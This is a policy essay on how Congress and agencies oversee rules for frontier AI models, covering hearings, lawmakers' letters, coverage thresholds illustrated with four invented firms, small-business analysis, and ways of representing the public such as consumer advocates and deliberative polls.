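Even a favourable GAO opinion might not lead Congress to act. In 2012 GAO decided that a federal policy on welfare waivers was a rule, and the House voted 250-164 to cancel it. The Senate never acted, according to Senator Schiff's office's *GAO CRA Opinions and Related Action on Joint Resolutions of Disapproval* (2025). The same route worked in 2018, when Congress cancelled a five-year-old bulletin on car loans, but the presidency had changed party since the bulletin was issued. The main benefit of an opinion on the review framework would be a finding that the framework should have gone to Congress before taking effect. That would give legislators a legal reason to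 demand the text, though GAO might struggle to write the opinion without seeing it.

### Do hearings change what agencies do?

After Firestone tyre failures had killed more than 100 people, Congress told the federal road safety agency to build a system for spotting defects by mid-2002. House members criticised the agency's slow progress at a hearing that February, and the agency finished the first phase nine months later. Members also complained at the hearing about an overdue rule on tyre-pressure warnings. The agency issued the rule in June, but a court struck it down, and by September 2004 the agency still hadn't replaced it.

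Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, recounts both episodes and then tests whether hearings help on average. He collected 14,431 agency failings from 1991 to 2012, using reports by inspectors general, GAO's lists of management challenges, and editorials in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Congress had held hearings on 5,202 of them. He paired each of these with a failing that got no hearing but was on the same subject, came from the same two-year Congress and was similar in other ways, such as press attention. About 33 percent of the failings with a hearing came up again the following year, compared with 41 percent of those they were paired with.

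That reduction is useful, though the matching can't rule out that committees choose problems agencies are about to fix anyway. A failing also counted as solved if none of the sources mentioned it again, so some may only have dropped out of the news. The estimated effect was somewhat smaller, and not statistically significant, for the most political subjects, such as rulemaking and an agency's attitude to the companies it regulates. Most disputes about frontier models would fall into that group.

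*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) examines whether oversight reduces improper payments, which are payments that an agency shouldn't have made or made in the wrong amount. Both parties want fewer of them, and auditors estimate the rate for each programme at risk. After an agency's officials testified about the problem, the agency's rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year, or 0.17 points when Ban and Hill compared individual programmes. Those reductions are small relative to the average rate, which rose from 4 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021. Using another statistical method, Ban and Hill found no substantial effect.

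Hearings may still work against a policy that the president supports, even though they achieve so little on improper payments, a problem that everyone wants to solve. Improper payments have many causes that no official can fix quickly, including old computer systems and missing paperwork, while publishing a seven-page framework takes one decision. Ban and Hill also cite research by Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, who found that hearings can lower a president's approval ratings. That gives the White House a reason to settle.

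Hearings on AI should become more frequent once Democrats control the committees. Kriner and Schickler found that divided government brought 44 more days of investigations than unified government between 1898 and 2014, according to LegBranch's *Who polices the administrative state?* (2018). But committees may pay too little attention to the White House, which has run much of the policy on frontier models. Feinstein (2017) found in *Designing Executive Agencies for Congressional Influence* that committees pay more attention to agencies whose leaders need Senate confirmation, and many White House aides don't need it.

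### Letters in public and in private

Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees agencies more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Much of this oversight consists of letters and calls from individual members, which are missed when only hearings are counted.

*Who Polices the Administrative State?* (Lowande 2018) draws on correspondence logs obtained from 16 agencies, covering about 50,000 contacts from 2007 to 2011. During that period, President Obama succeeded President Bush, and new appointees moved many agencies to the left. Lowande found almost no sign that Republicans wrote more after the change or that Democrats wrote less, as they would have if politics drove the contacts. Members wrote mainly because they sat on the relevant committee or because the matter affected their district. Representative Sam Liccardo, one of the four House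 members who questioned the June order against Anthropic, fits that pattern, since he represents part of Silicon Valley.

Politics matters more when members comment on proposed rules. Lowande and Rachel Potter examined 35 EPA proposals from 2007 to 2017, as Potter explains in Brookings' *Member comments*. The average member had a 5 percent chance of sending a substantive letter about any one rule, or about 27 of the 535 members per rule. Members who most disagreed with a proposal were three percentage points more likely to write than those who agreed with it. They were also more likely to ask for a longer comment period, which can be a way to delay a rule.

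Lowande suspects that members behave less politically when nobody is watching. That may be right, but the two studies also cover different kinds of letters. Many of the private contacts were about constituents' problems or grants, on which the parties have little reason to disagree.

Some evidence suggests that letters from legislators work. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found in *Legislators as Lobbyists* that the Labor Department was more likely to reverse an earlier decision on trade or redistributive policy when legislators asked it to. A department can probably grant such a request more easily than it can publish or abandon a framework that the president ordered.

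Legislators often learn of problems from letters, which software can now write. In a 2020 field experiment, reported in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered both kinds about equally often on three of the six issues, and answered the machine-written emails about two percentage points less often on the other three.

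The legislators and their staff evidently couldn't screen out the machine-written messages, though a reply doesn't show that an email changed anyone's mind. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so a group that wanted to block or promote an AI rule could cheaply set off a false alarm. An office could guard against this by phoning a sample of the constituents who seem to have written.

### Limits and remedies

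Officials can ignore letters from the minority party with few consequences. According to LegBranch, the first Trump administration initially told agencies not to answer Democrats' requests. Members of both parties condemned the instruction, perhaps because Republicans knew they would be in the minority again.

Congress once had a stronger tool, because many statutes let a single chamber cancel an executive decision without the president's approval. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, to remain in the country, and the House had voted to overrule them. The Court held that such a vote changes people's legal rights and is therefore legislation, which must pass both chambers and go to the president. It soon applied the same reasoning to vetoes of agency rules, including vetoes by both chambers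 together. Ban and Hill cite evidence that agencies had withdrawn proposals when they faced a possible veto, so Congress lost real influence. A law that let the House alone block an AI review framework would be unconstitutional for the same reason as the veto in *Chadha*.

Secrecy limits which members of Congress can act. Officials would normally give a classified briefing on the cyber test to a few committees, such as those on intelligence and the armed forces. Members who attend can't repeat what they hear, so they can't ask outside experts whether the test makes sense.

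Few congressional staff could judge the test, and Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In ordinary oversight, Potter and Lowande found that members who disagreed with a rule were most likely to comment when they had experienced staff. Brooker and Livermore (2017), in *Centralizing Congressional Oversight*, propose a new office of experts to review agency rules for Congress. An attempt in 2000 to give GAO that job failed.

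Congress can get around some of these limits by attaching conditions to money. It could hold back part of a White House office's administrative budget until officials send the review framework to the relevant committees. A president who vetoes the spending bill would also lose the rest of the money in it. The condition would need to be in the law itself, because agencies aren't legally bound by committee reports. Ban and Hill examined 75 House Appropriations Committee reports that raised the issue of improper payments and found no clear effect. Congress would also be wise not to withhold money for testing, since that would stop the reviews it wants to understand.

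*Chadha* also still lets Congress require officials to report a decision and wait before carrying it out. A legal duty to report would apply whichever party controlled the committees, but someone has to check the reports, as the Pentagon's incomplete notices about Anthropic showed. The laws on improper payments handle this better. Agencies have had to estimate and report their errors since 2002, and a 2010 law added yearly audits by inspectors general. The error rate hasn't fallen, but the public can at least see that. A similar law for frontier models could require officials to report how many they had reviewed, how long each review took and how often they had asked a developer to wait, and have an inspector general confirm the figures.

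## Which firms a deployment rule affects

Congress relies largely on outsiders to tell it about bad rules. On frontier AI, the outsiders with the best access to officials have been the big developers, but a deployment rule can help or harm many other companies:

- developers that the rule names or clearly covers
- developers near the line, which may be small, growing fast or publishing their weights
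- firms that build on the models, host them or buy them
- rivals that gain when a rule holds somebody else back

Officials have mostly consulted the developers they meant their rules to cover. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, the White House showed its review framework mainly to big companies, and smaller and open-source developers were largely absent. Anthropic could negotiate an end to the June export order, but its customer Legion could only sue. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, a competitor with no visible part in the decision gained work on a government contract.

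More kinds of firms and groups responded when officials or legislators published a text. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to computing thresholds in its response to BIS's 2024 reporting proposal (Omaar 2024, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). A coalition of start-ups objected to the Illinois bill at a public hearing.

A rule may help or hurt the firms it exempts. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports two opposite views of the framework's apparent exclusion of open models. One is that the makers of open models would face fewer obstacles while they try to catch up with the leaders. The other is that customers might prefer a closed model that seems to have the government's approval. Both could happen, since a bank may care more about approval than a start-up does.

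### Five ways to draw the line

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) contains a useful standard for judging tests of which firms a rule covers. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell early on that the law covers it, how simple coverage is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the result.

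| Test | What it measures | Who can verify it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations (California, New York, Illinois) | Computing used to train a model | The developer, while outsiders can usually only estimate | More developers cross it as computing gets cheaper, and models below it become more capable |
| More than 10^25 training operations (European Union) | The same | The developer, which must send the Commission its estimate and method | The same, but sooner |
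| More than $500 million in yearly revenue (the same three states, for the heaviest duties) | The size of a developer and its affiliates | Anyone, if the company publishes accounts | Inflation and a growing market bring in more ordinary companies |
| Classified capability test (Executive Order 14409) | A model's cyber abilities | The NSA and other officials with clearance | Rare abilities become common, so an old threshold catches too much |
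| Signature of an agreement (White House Accord) | A company's willingness to join | Anyone | New developers appear, and signatories can leave |

A developer can predict how much computation training will take before it starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Outsiders rarely know both numbers. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching, or expecting to reach, 10^25 operations, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, which makes the EU's test less rigid than the American ones.

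A computing threshold that now picks out frontier models could soon cover models well behind the frontier. Almost no model had passed 10^26 operations in 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the current number at a handful and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These figures count models rather than companies, and one developer may own several.

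Revenue is simpler to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would fall below the threshold. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rose sharply in February would not count as large until the following January.

The classified test comes closest to measuring the risk itself, at least for cyberattacks, but it does badly on all of California's criteria. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies. A foreign developer might also have trouble at home if it gave a model to an American intelligence agency. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that officials could widen or narrow their review without telling the public.

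A firm's signature on the Accord meets all of California's criteria but does not measure anything about the firm's model. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting on the Accord but did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Anyone can check who signed, but comparing how well signatories keep their promises is harder because, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord sets no common testing method.

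### Four invented firms

Suppose four companies sell their products in the United States and the EU. Titan is a leading developer. Sprout runs a popular chatbot and is growing fast. Lockpick, a start-up, makes a model that finds software vulnerabilities and publishes the model's weights. Clinic sells hospital software built on a version of Titan's model that Clinic has trained a little further.

| | Titan | Sprout | Lockpick | Clinic |
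|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24, on top of Titan's |
| Revenue last year | $12 billion | $420 million | $30 million | $2 billion |
| Cyber ability | High | Ordinary | High | Whatever Titan's model has |
| Over 10^26? | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Also a large developer under state law? | Yes | Not yet | No | Probably not |
| EU systemic-risk duties? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
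| Classified test and review? | Yes | Probably not | Able enough, but its weights are open | Only through Titan |
| Signed the Accord? | Yes | No | No | No |

**Sprout** trained a model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two. If Sprout counted each pair as one, its total would be 6 × 10^25, and it would fall outside the state laws. BIS specified in its 2024 proposal that each pair counts as two, but California's definition has no such instruction. Sprout needs to grow by only about a fifth to become a large developer.

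**Lockpick** may worry a security official more than Sprout does, but the EU's is the only one of the five tests that puts duties on Lockpick. The White House framework doesn't cover open models, and the company is too small for the state laws. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation might then be needed.

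**Clinic** probably has no obligations under these tests. New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But if officials ordered Titan to withdraw its model, as they ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, Clinic's product could stop working the same evening.

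Clinic's position is slightly less certain because of its extra training. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes Jeremy Kudon, who runs the start-up coalition that objected in Illinois, warning that companies adapting a large open model "typically fall into that definition" of frontier. California's wording partly supports him, because a model's computing total includes the original training run as well as later changes. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach the threshold, which suggests that Clinic should count only its own share.

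National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies that adapt models to examine closely whether the law covers them and to keep a written record of their assumptions. The EU's rule is clearer: a company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computing as went into the original, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Clinic used 1 percent, so it would not take on those duties.

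### When a rule covers fifteen firms

BIS estimated in 2024 that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded its reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the number to grow, although it could have raised the thresholds to slow that growth. New York may soon provide a firmer count, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the state to publish a list of registered large developers.

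So few companies develop frontier AI that whoever drafts a threshold can probably name the firms on each side of it. The small number also makes anonymous reporting harder. California will publish yearly incident figures without company names, but if only ten developers report, readers may guess which one had the accident, and officials may leave out useful detail to prevent that.

In American law, the right to a hearing can depend on whether the government is making a rule for a class or a decision about individuals. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged landowners for paving a street and let them object only in writing. The Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a hearing at which they could argue and, if necessary, present evidence. *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) concerned Colorado's decision to raise the taxable value of all property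 in Denver by 40 percent. The Court held that no owner had a right to a hearing, because too many people were affected for each to have a say and they could use their power as voters instead. It distinguished the paving case because those landowners had been "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

A rule for frontier developers resembles both cases. It is written in general terms, like the tax increase, but it may affect fewer parties than the paving charge did. The affected companies can't prevail by voting, though they have other ways to be heard.

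Firms probably wouldn't be entitled to hearings just because a rule affects few of them. In *Anaconda Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could limit sulphur emissions in a Montana county without a trial-type hearing, even though the limit would affect only Anaconda's smelter. A firm has a stronger claim to a hearing when the decision depends on disputed facts about that firm.

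By that standard, Titan doesn't need a hearing on whether its figure of 4 exceeds the threshold of 1. Sprout might need a short one on how to count its operations. The case for a hearing is strongest for the classified test, where an official judges one model on evidence its developer may never see. An unclassified summary and a chance to reply would at least let the developer correct a mistake, such as a test run on an outdated version.

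The Constitution guarantees a hearing only when the government takes away liberty or property, and officials can say that a voluntary review takes away neither. A developer would therefore struggle to demand a hearing on constitutional grounds. Congress could still require one by statute, or the White House could offer one.

Officials should also publish a short reason each time they bring a model under the rule. Developers with models near the threshold would learn where it is, and rivals could see whether officials treated similar models alike. A notice would tell attackers that a model is powerful, but developers usually announce that themselves.

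### What the small-business analysis misses

The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires an agency that proposes a rule to estimate how many small businesses it will affect and what it will cost them, and to consider whether a lighter version would work. The agency can skip this analysis if it certifies that the rule won't have a significant impact on a substantial number of small businesses.

BIS certified that its reporting proposal would not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses. It defined a small business as one with at most $47 million in yearly revenue and 1,500 employees, and a company of that size could hardly afford the computing that would trigger a report. BIS expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. The certification was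 reasonable because the proposal required nothing of small firms and did not threaten their access to models.

If a rule delays or withdraws a model, the agency wouldn't have to count the small firms that depend on that model, even though there might be thousands of them. In *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1985), small customers faced higher electricity prices because of a federal rule about what utilities could charge for. The D.C. Circuit held that the agency had to analyse only the effects on small businesses that the rule itself regulated. Clinic's smaller competitors would be in the same position as those electricity customers.

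Nobody has to study how a rule would affect mid-sized firms like Sprout. This is another gap, in addition to the one for interim rules such as BIS's. A developer with $200 million in revenue is above BIS's limit for small firms but below the state laws' threshold for large ones.

As a partial remedy in other industries, Congress requires the EPA, OSHA and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consult small businesses before proposing a rule that would affect them significantly. Congress could extend that duty to whichever office writes rules on frontier models, and could tell it to invite firms that build on the models as well as those that train them.

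### Do the rules favour the biggest developers?

Critics say that costly rules protect the companies that can afford to comply, and that secret rules protect those that know what officials want. Defenders reply that duties should fall on the developers whose models pose the risk, and that the riskiest models mostly come from the biggest developers.

The complaint about cost is weak when applied to the state laws. The requirement for outside audits applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers. Kudon had told Illinois senators that the audits would be expensive for start-ups with few or no lawyers. New York charges large developers a share of its new office's running costs, but this is also unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers paid equal shares, each would pay $1 million, or at most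 0.2 percent of its revenue.

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill, and Anthropic was among those that suggested amendments. OpenAI cited the prospect of a common national standard, and both companies already publish much of what the law requires. These are more likely reasons for their support than a wish to burden competitors, since small competitors don't face the heaviest duties.

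Kudon's better argument is that, as the AI market grows, half a billion dollars in revenue will no longer mark a company as very large. Legislators could review the figure regularly, as California plans to do. They could also phase duties in, so that a company like Sprout doesn't face all of them at once in January.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. Titan's staff have read the framework and can schedule the 30-day review. Sprout doesn't know whether its next model qualifies, so it must either set aside a month it may not need or risk officials telling it late that the model needs review. If it guesses wrong, it might miss its planned launch and let a competitor release first.

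So far there is no public evidence that any developer has lost customers because of the framework. Government decisions also do not always help the leading developers. The June order and the Pentagon's exclusion both hurt Anthropic, one of the largest developers, and its competitors stood to gain.

The reply about risk justifies putting more duties on Titan, but not hiding the criteria from Sprout or exempting Lockpick just because it is small. If a start-up's model can find vulnerabilities as well as Titan's can, officials should want to test it before release, particularly since nobody can recall published weights. They could keep the start-up's costs down by testing it themselves for free. The Next Web suggests that briefing open-source developers would settle most of the complaint about competition. A briefing would help only the firms invited to it, so officials would need to publish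 the criteria to help developers they had never heard of.

### How an agency could list the affected firms

An agency could find most of the firms a rule would affect in a few weeks, before it settles the text:

1. **Apply the draft test to known models.** Publish the number of developers it covers, and their names unless there is a specific reason for secrecy. If the test is classified, use a rough public threshold of the kind De Mooy proposed.
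2. **Move the line.** Work out which developers would come in if the computing threshold were three times lower or the revenue line were halved. Those companies may cross the real line within a year or two, and some may already be avoiding it.
3. **Trace the customers.** Ask the covered developers and the cloud companies that resell their models what kinds of firms depend on them. The government's own contracts are another source. Estimate what a 30-day delay or a sudden withdrawal would cost a typical customer.
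4. **Identify the likely winners.** Find out which companies sell the nearest substitute, including foreign ones and makers of open models. Their advice may be good, but officials should know what they stand to gain.
5. **Contact firms in every group.** Small firms seldom watch the Federal Register, so an agency would have to go to them, perhaps through trade associations. It should publish a list of whom it consulted and when.
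6. **Let companies dispute their inclusion.** Send each covered developer the reasons and the unclassified evidence, set a short deadline for a reply, and publish the final reason in a paragraph.
7. **Repeat the count every year.** If the number of covered developers has tripled, the agency should be able to explain whether the danger has spread or the test has aged.

In an emergency, officials could act first and start identifying the customers the next morning. They would at least find companies like Legion before those companies had to go to court to get officials' attention.

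## Who speaks for the public interest

Within a few weeks, an agency could list most of the firms a rule affects, but the people it affects are harder to list and much harder to consult. Nearly everyone who argues about frontier AI claims to want what is best for the public, but they mean different things by that.

### Three accounts of the public interest

In *Where it all starts*, Bitonti (2020) sorts definitions of the public interest into five types. Three of them lead to quite different judgments of the 30-day government review that the White House asks developers to accept before they share a powerful model with trusted partners.

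On one account, the public interest is the sum of what individuals want. The review serves it if support outweighs opposition, allowing for how strongly each side feels. The review would probably meet this test, since 65 percent of Americans said in the Annenberg survey that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Pieraccini, in *The public interest in environmental law*, objects that this approach takes people's interests as given, which works badly when a decision affects many different publics and knowledge is uncertain. Few people, for instance, can have a settled view on how long officials should test a model.

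Other theorists define the public interest as whatever a fair procedure produces. They would object to how the 30 days were chosen, because three developers commented on a draft of the framework while the public couldn't. If the White House had consulted widely and responded to the comments, they might have found 10 or 90 days just as acceptable.

Another view treats the public interest as a standard, such as safety or welfare, that experts can assess better than voters. According to Public Sector's *Pursuing the public interest* (2020), technocratic policy analysts are very familiar with this kind of view. An expert would ask whether reviews catch dangerous flaws that developers have missed, and whether 30 days is enough time to fix them. The American journalist Walter Lippmann gave the best-known version, in which the public interest is what people would choose if they saw clearly and thought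 rationally. His definition is hard to apply. The essay *Realizing the public interest* quotes Lippmann, but its writer, who edited the journal *The Public Interest* for thirty years, ended up less certain how to define the term.

Suppose most people want a 90-day review, a fair hearing leads to a compromise of 30 days, and testers know they find nearly every serious flaw in the first ten days. Each account would then support a different length. Boot (2024) proposes a definition in *The Public Interest* that could narrow the dispute. He thinks something is in the public interest if it gives people more opportunity to pursue the aims they all share as equal members of the public. Almost everyone wants working hospitals and power grids, whatever they think of AI. That is a good argument for having some review, though it doesn't settle the length.

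The procedural account best fits the argument over the White House framework, because critics have objected more to the secrecy than to the 30 days. But anyone who relies on a fair procedure has to decide who must have a say in it.

### Stewart's model and its critics

American judges have tried to answer that question by changing the purpose of administrative law, as the law professor Richard Stewart described in *The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975). Judges had once mainly protected the companies that an agency regulated. In the late 1960s, after the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and others argued that industries had captured their regulators, judges began to let environmental and consumer groups take part in agency decisions and sue over them. They also made agencies respond to what each side submitted. Stewart called this "interest representation". The Center for Progressive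 Reform describes it as a pluralist model, in which competing groups try to influence the agency's decisions.

Stewart doubted the model from the start. In *Administrative Law in the Twenty-First Century* (2003), he points out that the representatives appoint themselves and may not answer to the people they claim to represent. A compromise between them may also be bad for the public, or even unlawful.

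Later critics have found that the model tends to favour companies. Murphy (2012) compares participation rights to hammers for pounding agencies, and argues that regulated companies can generally swing them harder than public interest groups can. Komesar and Wagner, in *The Administrative Process from the Bottom Up*, argue that this happens even when judges want to help the public. An agency that fears a lawsuit writes a long, defensive rule and settles the main points beforehand with whoever is most likely to sue. Groups with little money then struggle to understand the rule, let alone challenge it. Seidenfeld, in *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State*, prefers an ideal in which citizens and officials deliberate about the common good instead of bargaining.

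The White House's review gives outsiders fewer rights than Stewart's model would. They had no right to comment on the framework, and officials don't have to explain its terms to them.

### Who is missing, and why

A review before release affects several large groups of people who had no part in designing it:

- ordinary users, who may wait up to a month longer for a better model
- people whom a criminal could harm with the model although they never use it, such as patients of a hacked hospital
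- workers whose jobs or tools the model may change
- people abroad, who face the same attacks but can't vote in American elections
- future people, who would live with the results of a catastrophe or of slower progress in medicine

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. Suppose a better review would be worth $10 to each of 100 million users, or $1 billion in total. A $2 million campaign for it would be an excellent investment for the group. But no user would have reason to spend more than $10, and each would benefit even without contributing, so most would leave it to others. A developer that stood to lose $50 million from the same change could pay for the opposing campaign by itself.

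Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can offer members something that outsiders don't get. Unions can do this, which helps explain why the AFL-CIO was able to campaign against the June draft of a national AI law. Users have no equivalent organisation. Potential victims of misuse are in a worse position because they don't know they will be harmed, and future people can't organise at all. People abroad have governments to represent them, but those governments had no formal channel for doing so when the June export order cut off their citizens.

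The same thing happens with much older dangers. Komesar and Wagner cite a finding that public interest groups filed no comments on about half of the EPA's rules on toxic air pollution, even though this pollution can affect anyone.

A large organisation can sometimes stand in for the public when they want the same thing. A bank and its customers both want the bank's systems fixed before attackers get a new model. This is the main idea of the order, which aims to have developers and infrastructure operators find and repair software flaws together, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. But the bank has no reason to speak up for customers of a smaller bank that isn't a trusted partner.

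### Calculations and polls as substitutes

Officials can try to work out what absent people would gain or lose. President Reagan ordered agencies in 1981 to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules, and later presidents kept the system. Stewart sees cost-benefit analysis as a counterweight to interest representation, because in principle it counts everyone's interests, including those of people who never write in. He also thinks it often neglects who gains and who loses, overlooks things without a market price, and proceeds without public debate.

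It works especially badly for rare catastrophes. For example, a hypothetical review might cost $20 million in delay and staff time and prevent one in ten catastrophes that would each do $1 trillion of damage.

| Chance that the model causes a catastrophe without a review | Expected benefit of the review | Compared with its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Five times as much |
| 1 in 5,000 | $20 million | Equal |
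| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 | One two-hundredth |

No AI catastrophe of this size has happened before, so the estimated chance of one, and therefore the answer, depends almost entirely on the analyst's guess. The calculation is still useful because officials only need to decide whether the chance is above or below 1 in 5,000. Analysts also usually give less weight to later harms. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a death a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of a death today, so future people hardly affect the total.

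Pollsters ask people directly, but small changes in wording can change the answers. In an American experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg found that many more people would refuse to "allow" public speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them. Pollsters might likewise get noticeably different results for the same policy depending on whether they ask if the government should "forbid" companies to release untested models or "allow" them to.

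AI polls have similar problems. The NBC exit poll in November combined AI with data centres. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but some of them may not want AI to make those decisions. The project warns that its 1,103 participants in 69 countries are not a nationally representative sample. Polls can show whether people want more or less regulation, but they are a poor way to choose between 30 days and 60 days.

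### Groups that claim the public

When President Truman criticised Washington lobbyists at a 1948 press conference, a reporter asked whether he also opposed lobbyists who supported his own programme. Bitonti recounts that Truman said he would probably call them "citizens appearing in the Public Interest", and everybody laughed.

Groups on the right and the left both claimed to speak for the public on AI in 2026. In May the conservative group Humans First organised a letter to the White House from more than 60 people affiliated with President Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon. The signatories accused "unelected elites" of experimenting on the public and asked for mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). On the left, Public Citizen, which Nader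 founded, joined the September letter asking the White House to publish its framework.

Both requests may well be in the public interest, but neither letter is good evidence of what most people want. *Second-Order Participation in Administrative Law* (Seifter, 2016) looks at how advocacy groups govern themselves. Some give members real power, while others have no members. The most effective lobbying groups tend to involve their members less, because consulting members slows a group down and makes it harder to take a focused position or appeal to donors. Judges and agencies seldom ask what kind of group they are hearing from.

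Seifter suggests that these groups disclose more about how they work and for whom, not that officials shun them. An official who receives a letter about the 30-day review could ask each signatory how many members it has, who funds it and who approved its position. Funding matters because companies' grants can influence which nonprofits comment on a rule. A group of security experts with no members may be right about the cyber test, but it has no special knowledge of what users want.

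### Advocates with public funding

Most American states have an office that represents customers when a regulator sets electricity prices. Legislatures created these offices because the decisions greatly affect individual customers, who could not realistically take part in such complex proceedings, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*. Their funding comes from sources such as state budgets or a charge on utilities. The National Council on Electricity Policy (2022) found that five states had no advocate.

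This remedy has better evidence behind it than the others. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector*, studied price reviews from 1980 to 2007. In states with advocates, regulators allowed utilities' shareholders an average return 0.45 percentage points lower than in states without them. That reduced a typical utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7 percent. Households also paid less relative to other customers. The energy research group RMI cites an estimate that advocates saved the average household $42 a year, or 3.6 percent of its bill.

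States that create advocates may differ from the rest in other ways, though Fremeth and his co-authors controlled for many of them. Holburn found in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* that Democratic state governments were more likely to create advocates when they were less sure of being re-elected. They apparently wanted to protect customers from whoever governed next. Legislators who favour strict AI rules but expect to lose power would have the same reason to create an AI advocate.

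Komesar and Wagner propose public advocates for federal rules in general. The advocates would read every important rule, file detailed comments and explain the issues to the people affected. Courts could then look more closely at the objections the advocates raised.

Representing the public on AI releases would be harder than representing electricity customers, who nearly all want lower bills. Users may want a model sooner, while people exposed to misuse may want a longer review, so one office might need separate advocates for the two groups. The advocates would also need security clearances. Because the order promises developers confidentiality and nondisclosure, as IAPP notes, advocates without a right of access would have only the information available to journalists.

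### Citizens' panels

In a deliberative poll, researchers recruit a sample of the public, give participants balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, then record their views. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's AI law, which covers automated decisions on matters such as jobs and housing. The researchers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. Even in a perfectly random sample of 52, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the Colorado group could reveal only large differences of opinion.

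StateScoop reported that Colorado agreed on changes to its law in 2026 through a working group set up after months of tension between consumer advocates and the technology industry. There is no public sign that the deliberative poll played any part.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in another deliberative poll, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies collaborated on the forum, while academics and nonprofits checked the briefing material for balance. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks but more open to it if the user had to approve each final action. That answer is more useful than a yes or no from an ordinary poll, but no government had promised to respond to the project.

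Public support for AI can depend heavily on who chooses the information people receive. In an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and his colleagues, summarised on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, people became more supportive of using AI in decisions after they learned about specific uses. A briefing on specific failures might have made them less supportive.

A panel on the 30-day review could hear from a developer, a hospital's head of security and an independent tester, then discuss how long a delay is worth accepting for a given amount of protection. Officials would need to promise in advance to reply in writing, and they might need outside help to run the panel. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

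### Reaching people who don't reply

An agency can hear from more people without creating a new office or panel. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018) advises agencies to work out which affected people are likely to be missing and contact them directly, because a notice in the Federal Register mostly reaches those who would have responded anyway. It also advises them to start before settling on a proposal, provide material non-experts can understand, and help with obstacles such as language and distance. When they publish the proposal, they should explain how early comments influenced it.

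Some agencies have sought out the public's views on their rules. The Forest Service held forums and roundtables with forest visitors, Native American communities and local officials for a 2012 rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau put draft mortgage forms on its website and asked for reactions.

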